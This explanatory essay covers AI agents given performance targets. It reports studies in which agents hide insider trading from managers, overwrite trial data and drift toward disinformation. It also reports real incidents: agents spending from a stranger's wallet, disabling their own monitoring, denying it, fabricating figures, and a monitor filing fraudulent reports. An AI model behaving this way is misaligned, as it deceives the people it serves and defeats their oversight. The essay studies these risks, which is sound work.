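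Somebody also has to pay when an AI agent causes harm. Hadfield and Koh consider making a registered person or company responsible for everything the agent does, but courts seldom hold people liable for what they could not have foreseen. Another option is to make the agent a legal person with assets that a court could seize. But this could bring back limited liability. An owner who gave an AI agent $100,000 and told it to make $1 million would keep the profits if it succeeded, but anyone it harmed could recover only what was left of the $100,000.

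## AI agents given performance targets

Researchers can test directly whether an AI agent told to make $1 million would cheat to do so. Since 2023, they have been putting language models in a manager's role, usually with a target that is hard to meet honestly.

### An inside tip

In the best-known early test, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had OpenAI's GPT-4 play an investment manager at a fictional firm. The firm wanted better results, and the model received a tip about an unannounced merger. In many runs it traded on the tip and hid the reason from its manager, although nobody had told it to lie. GPT-4 is long out of date, but researchers still use the scenario.

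Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, reran the experiment on seven publicly downloadable models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. They varied the instructions, from ethical to ruthless, and the circumstances, such as a threat to the organisation or a high risk of getting caught. They ran each combination 100 times on each model, for a total of 14,000 runs, each with a single AI agent.

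The agent traded on the tip in 35.4 per cent of runs. In 90.8 per cent of those, it hid the tip from its manager, and it nearly always lied when the manager asked about it directly. It therefore both hid the tip and lied about it under direct questioning in about 31 per cent of all runs.

Teams of three AI agents traded on the tip more often than a single agent did, in 68.2 per cent of runs, but once they had traded, they hid it about as often. One agent gathered information, another recommended a trade, and the third made the decision and reported to the manager. The second agent's recommendation may have made the tip look like ordinary research to the third. The job descriptions may also have contributed, because the first agent's role included passing on private as well as public information.

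Ethical instructions did little to stop teams of agents from lying under pressure. When the scenario included an existential threat, teams with ethical instructions kept up a lie in 80 per cent of runs, 71 percentage points more than single agents with the same instructions.

Training worked better than instructions. Onyame and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honest answers, none of which involved share trading. The share of single-agent runs in which a model lied and kept lying when asked directly fell from 31 to 16 per cent. It fell to 6 per cent after a second stage, in which a smaller model trained for honesty guided each model's own answers. An employer can change a manager's pay or hire someone else, but can't quickly retrain the manager's character.

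None of the seven models was a leading model in 2026, and another AI model judged which reports were deceptive. The differences between conditions are therefore more informative than the exact rates.

### Ordered to hit a figure, or only told about it

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) compares ordering AI agents to reach a target with mentioning the target and letting them draw their own conclusions, as a bank might do with sales figures for its staff. Each of its 40 tasks runs on a simulated computer and has rules to respect and a target to reach. Some of the files and checks contain deliberate loopholes.

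In one task, the AI agent must recruit 50 patients a day for a clinical trial. The database holds 55 patients, of whom 30 qualify and 25 narrowly fail on a laboratory result. One model decided that the 25 results might be data entry errors and overwrote them all, much as the European loan officers did with customers' debts.

Each task came in two versions. In one, the instructions ordered the agent to reach the figure. In the other, they only described what reaching it would bring, such as a good chance of having a paper accepted. The current version of the study covers 12 models, including several released in 2026. These are the results for five of them and for all 12 together:

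| Model | Broke the rules when ordered | Broke the rules when only told |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.5% | 45.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 45.0% | 27.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.2% | 56.4% |
| All 12 models | 33.5% | 29.2% |

Ordering the models to reach the figure made little difference. In 50 cases a model broke the rules only when ordered to reach it, and in 30 it did so only when the instructions just mentioned it. Li and colleagues suggest that a blunt order, unlike a hint, can resemble the harmful requests that models learn to refuse. But both versions mention a figure, so the comparison cannot show how often the agents would have cheated with no target.

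The choice of model mattered far more than the wording. All 12 models worked under effectively the same contract, so a principal choosing among them faces adverse selection. The record of an earlier version is an unreliable guide, since the rate of violations rose from 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 21.2 per cent for GPT-5.5, and from 40.0 to 62.8 per cent between two versions of Grok. The newest models still differ widely. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, the rate of reward hacking was 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати*. Gray Swan used different tasks, so comparing its rates with the earlier ones can't show whether models have improved.

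The setting also affected how often models manipulated data. In two nearly identical tasks, an AI agent had to check whether experimental data met a statistical threshold and report the result. Models manipulated the data in 66.7 per cent of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in 4.5 per cent when preparing a grant renewal. Each figure comes from at most 24 runs, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. An agent that passes a test in one role may therefore fail in another that uses the same tools.

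Li and colleagues also asked the models to judge their own runs afterwards. The models judged 247 of their 298 violations to be wrong. They could therefore usually recognise the misconduct when acting as judges, but this does not prove that they weighed the rules while working on the task.

The study is a stress test, and its rates don't estimate how often AI agents cheat at work. Nearly half the tasks come from healthcare and only four from finance. AI judges scored all the runs, and no human checked the scores.

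### Training for sales, votes and attention

In those tests the target appears in the instructions. A developer can also build a target into the training, which is closer to promoting the staff who sell most. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. Another language model played a simulated audience of 20 characters, who chose between two versions of each text. Training then made the model more likely to write like the winning version. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version.

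The instructions told the models to stay truthful. After training by the second method, most kinds of false statement nevertheless became more common:

| Share of messages | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Campaign statements with disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
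| Social media posts with disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

One trained model, for example, described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. The audience could not check the claim, so the invented detail could only help the model.

The paper's summary makes the trade-off look more precise than it is. It pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the sales figure raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 per cent. The sales figure also measures wins in contests between models rather than sales in the usual sense. The trained Llama model won 56.3 per cent of its contests against the untrained one, 6.3 percentage points more than a tie.

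Some of the increases are also small in absolute terms. Llama's misrepresentation rose by about three pitches in a test set of 1,024 products, which could easily be chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the near-tripling of disinformation in Qwen's posts. Llama's posts became more accurate, so competition for attention does not always reward falsehood.

Human participants also preferred the trained Llama model's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons. But they made a single choice and never received the product. A real seller that falsely advertises its watch cases as silicone has to deal with returns and complaints, and a developer could train on those too if it waited for them.

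Training in this experiment discarded the losing pitches, and those that remained were slightly less honest, even though nobody rewarded lying itself. Wells Fargo's managers similarly threatened to fire bankers who missed their sales goals.

### Language models as fund managers

Several teams have had language models manage portfolios of shares. Most of these tests measure skill, and the results show problems familiar from choosing human managers. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) attributes its AI agents' returns to the market as a whole (beta) rather than to anything the agents added as managers (alpha). The agents sold near the bottom of the 2020 crash and bought back late, and a simple rule that follows price trends made more than any of them. They earned as much without news headlines as with them.

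Some of the agents beat a fund that tracks the American market, but a single year's run was not enough to tell most of the models apart. An investor choosing between AI agents on one year's returns therefore has the same difficulty as one choosing between hedge funds, although she can rerun an AI agent on past data as often as she likes.

A good result is also hard to attribute to one model's skill. In *OpenPM* (2026), five models built portfolios from identical research. Four of the five beat an even split across the same shares in one version of the test when GPT-5 had written the research, the best by 5.3 percentage points, but none did when DeepSeek-V3.2 had written it. A developer who rewarded the model that picks the portfolio would partly be rewarding the model that wrote the research.

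AI agents also take risks that their principals may not want. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) reports a 51-share test in which language models put more of their money into a few shares than a standard mathematical method did. Outside risk limits also cut back the models' positions far more often. The paper attributes this to the models reasoning about one company at a time and overlooking how shares move together. A manager chasing a bonus might hold a similar portfolio, so concentrated positions alone do not show that an agent has a bad incentive.

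Instructions affect how much risk AI agents take. The models in *PortBench* (2026) put 17.5 percentage points more of the portfolio into shares and cryptocurrency when the client profile was aggressive rather than conservative. A promise of money seems to matter much less. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) removed the imaginary payment from questions about risk, and GPT's score for choosing consistently fell by just 0.004 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

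There is little direct evidence on whether an AI agent scored by a hedge fund's fee formula would gamble as a human manager might. The formula gives the agent a reason to gamble, and the agent has no savings or career to make it cautious.

Rankings can reward risk even if the agents have no information about them and, unlike fund managers in a tournament, are not trying to win. Suppose a developer tests ten AI agents for a year and keeps the one with the highest return. None has any skill, but one takes three times as much risk as the others. It has about a 31 per cent chance of coming first, compared with 10 per cent if all ten took the same risk. The developer will probably keep one of the other nine in any one test, but repeated tests will favour agents that take more risk.

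Ranking agents does not always favour bad conduct. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), AI agents competed for points called karma, and the two that relied most on harmful strategies finished ninth and tenth, with the most erratic gains. Removals contributed to erratic gains in that contest, so misconduct had a downside. But both agents were versions of Gemma and may have ranked low because they were weaker models.

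### What people ask AI agents to do

In the cases so far, the principal wanted honest work but set a careless target. A principal may also prefer not to know how the agent meets the target. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues gave people tasks in which they could earn more by cheating, and had them instruct a machine to do the work.

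People asked for more cheating when they didn't have to spell it out, and could instead choose the examples the machine learned from or set it a general goal. The preprint *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour* reports that this happened whether people chose to delegate or had to, so the effect can't arise only because dishonest people are keener to delegate. A vague goal seems to let people benefit from a lie without feeling that they have lied.

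In other experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a language model or a human agent. The models were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. This difference was larger than the difference in what people requested, and they did not always ask the models to cheat more than the humans.

Replacing human agents with more compliant AI agents can increase fraud even if the principals are no more dishonest. Suppose 30 of 100 principals ask for a fraudulent result. Human agents who comply half the time would commit 15 frauds, while AI agents that comply 90% of the time would commit 27. Some of an ordinary firm's protection against fraud comes from subordinates who refuse or object, as the head of Wells Fargo's West Coast branches did over the sales goals.

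Köbis and colleagues found that explicit, task-specific prohibitions made AI agents less likely to comply with dishonest instructions but usually did not stop them entirely. Like other contracts, such prohibitions are incomplete, and a principal who set a vague goal to avoid knowing how it would be met is unlikely to write them.

### Incidents at OpenAI

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of unauthorised behaviour by its AI agents, most of them from May or June. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, drawing on a Fortune report, describes the four newest. Testers were running the agents, but the money and systems involved were real.

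In one case, an agent needed to buy something to complete its task and paid from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. In its written reasoning, the agent considered whether it had permission, then assumed that the owner had abandoned the money. Another agent kept trying after a government website rejected its request, and eventually downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. OpenAI discovered three of the four cases only in August or September, although all of them dated from June.

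An earlier case more closely resembles a manager's misreporting. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, someone asked a model a routine question about earnings in a Californian county, and when the model could not retrieve the figures, it made some up and presented them as data from the source.

On 20 October OpenAI described two more incidents, in which AI agents weakened the systems that monitored them. One had been told not to send messages while it searched a chat history, and took this as a reason to turn off alerts to the security team. The other removed its monitoring while moving a program, to match a reference version, and then told the user that it had not. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, carried by The Pulse of NH, 2026) reports OpenAI as saying that this could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pushes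 on too hard with its task. But the company had no satisfying explanation, and *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that it had not ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring.

The benign explanation fits the agent that turned off the alerts, since it interpreted a real instruction too broadly. It is less convincing for the agent that denied removing its monitor, because the denial did not help complete the task. The denial could still have been an ordinary error, as language models often misdescribe their own work.

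Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award, has hypothesized that training can reinforce cheating. If an agent cheats and the scoring program doesn't detect it, the agent still gets the reward and becomes more likely to cheat again. Bengio proposed this as a possible explanation for an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The hypothesis is plausible because *Moloch's Bargain* shows a similar process on a small scale, with a simulated audience that could not tell which claims were false.

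The published incidents show that misconduct also happens outside invented scenarios, but not how common it is, because the reports don't compare the 19 cases with the number of tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without trouble.

### Self-interest, obedience or the test itself

A fund manager who hides a bad trade protects his bonus, but it is less clear what an AI agent would gain. Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that the 2023 insider-trading study could not show what GPT-4 stood to gain, if anything. The prompt supplied both the role of investment manager and the objective, so GPT-4 may have continued a story about a dishonest trader without having any aim of its own.

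Shkolnikov tested this on two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. Each model played a trader who had already used the tip, and its manager asked whether it had received non-public information. Shkolnikov measured how strongly the model leaned towards a false "No" before it answered. This avoids counting false answers that occur only because language models choose their words partly at random.

The models' preference for concealment was stronger when the manager had no other information about the trade, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. This is evidence that the concealment was not just careless error, since a lie is useful only if the listener can be misled. But the effect depended heavily on the question's wording, and nearly vanished for Qwen when the wording was negative.

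The result of a further test is hard to explain by self-interest. Shkolnikov told the models that their objective was to maximise quarterly returns, and varied whether hiding the tip would protect the trade's gains or forfeit them. A trader who cared about returns would hide the tip in the first case and admit to it in the second. With positively worded questions, the objective increased concealment by 12 points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen when hiding the tip was profitable, but also by 3 and 4 points when hiding it lost money. The models seem to have associated a profit-seeking trader with secrecy, even when secrecy lost money. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory, because checks suggested that the models had not reliably registered which choice was profitable.

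Onyame and colleagues found high rates of deception under existential threat, which they interpret as a sign of self-preservation. But they describe the threat as one to the organisation, so an agent that breaks the law to save its employer may instead be showing misplaced loyalty.

Literal obedience explains more of the evidence. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier calls it "genie behavior", in which an AI model grants a wish by unexpected and sometimes harmful means. But the agents in the study by Li and colleagues were also told to follow the rules, so those that cheated disobeyed one instruction to meet the target. They gave the target too much weight, and the differences between models suggest that this weight depends largely on training.

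The tests may also distort the results. Leading models can often recognise an artificial test and change their behaviour to suit it, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), a report on OpenAI's research. This can also make models look worse than they are. Models more inclined to reason about tests heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases, according to the same report, possibly because a model that recognises a test may treat a loophole as the intended solution.

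The remedy depends on why the agent acted as it did. If it followed its instructions too literally, the principal can write fuller ones. If it learned a bad habit in training, the principal can choose or train a different model. Bonuses and penalties would help only if the agent cared about them, and these experiments provide little evidence that it does.

### Monitoring AI agents

Whatever causes the misconduct, the principal first has to notice it. Many models work through a problem in text before they act, and reading that text can help. In one run of the insider-trading test, a Llama model wrote that it needed to deny knowing about the merger. It then told its manager that its algorithms had spotted a promising trend, which would have looked like good research without the written reasoning.

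Developers now commonly use one language model to review another's actions, its reasoning or both. This brings back the problem that monitors are themselves agents. In the hospital data case, OpenAI had another AI model check the agent's answers, but that model did not consistently flag the unauthorised behaviour. In an incident on 6 October, the monitoring model tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation's results, according to Financiarul.

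The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before release, tracks how easily monitors can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. In the institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. An agent's written reasoning is therefore becoming a less dependable safeguard, so principals who rely on it will need other evidence, such as records of what the agent did. The institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists financial services among the high-stakes settings where people may use such agents.
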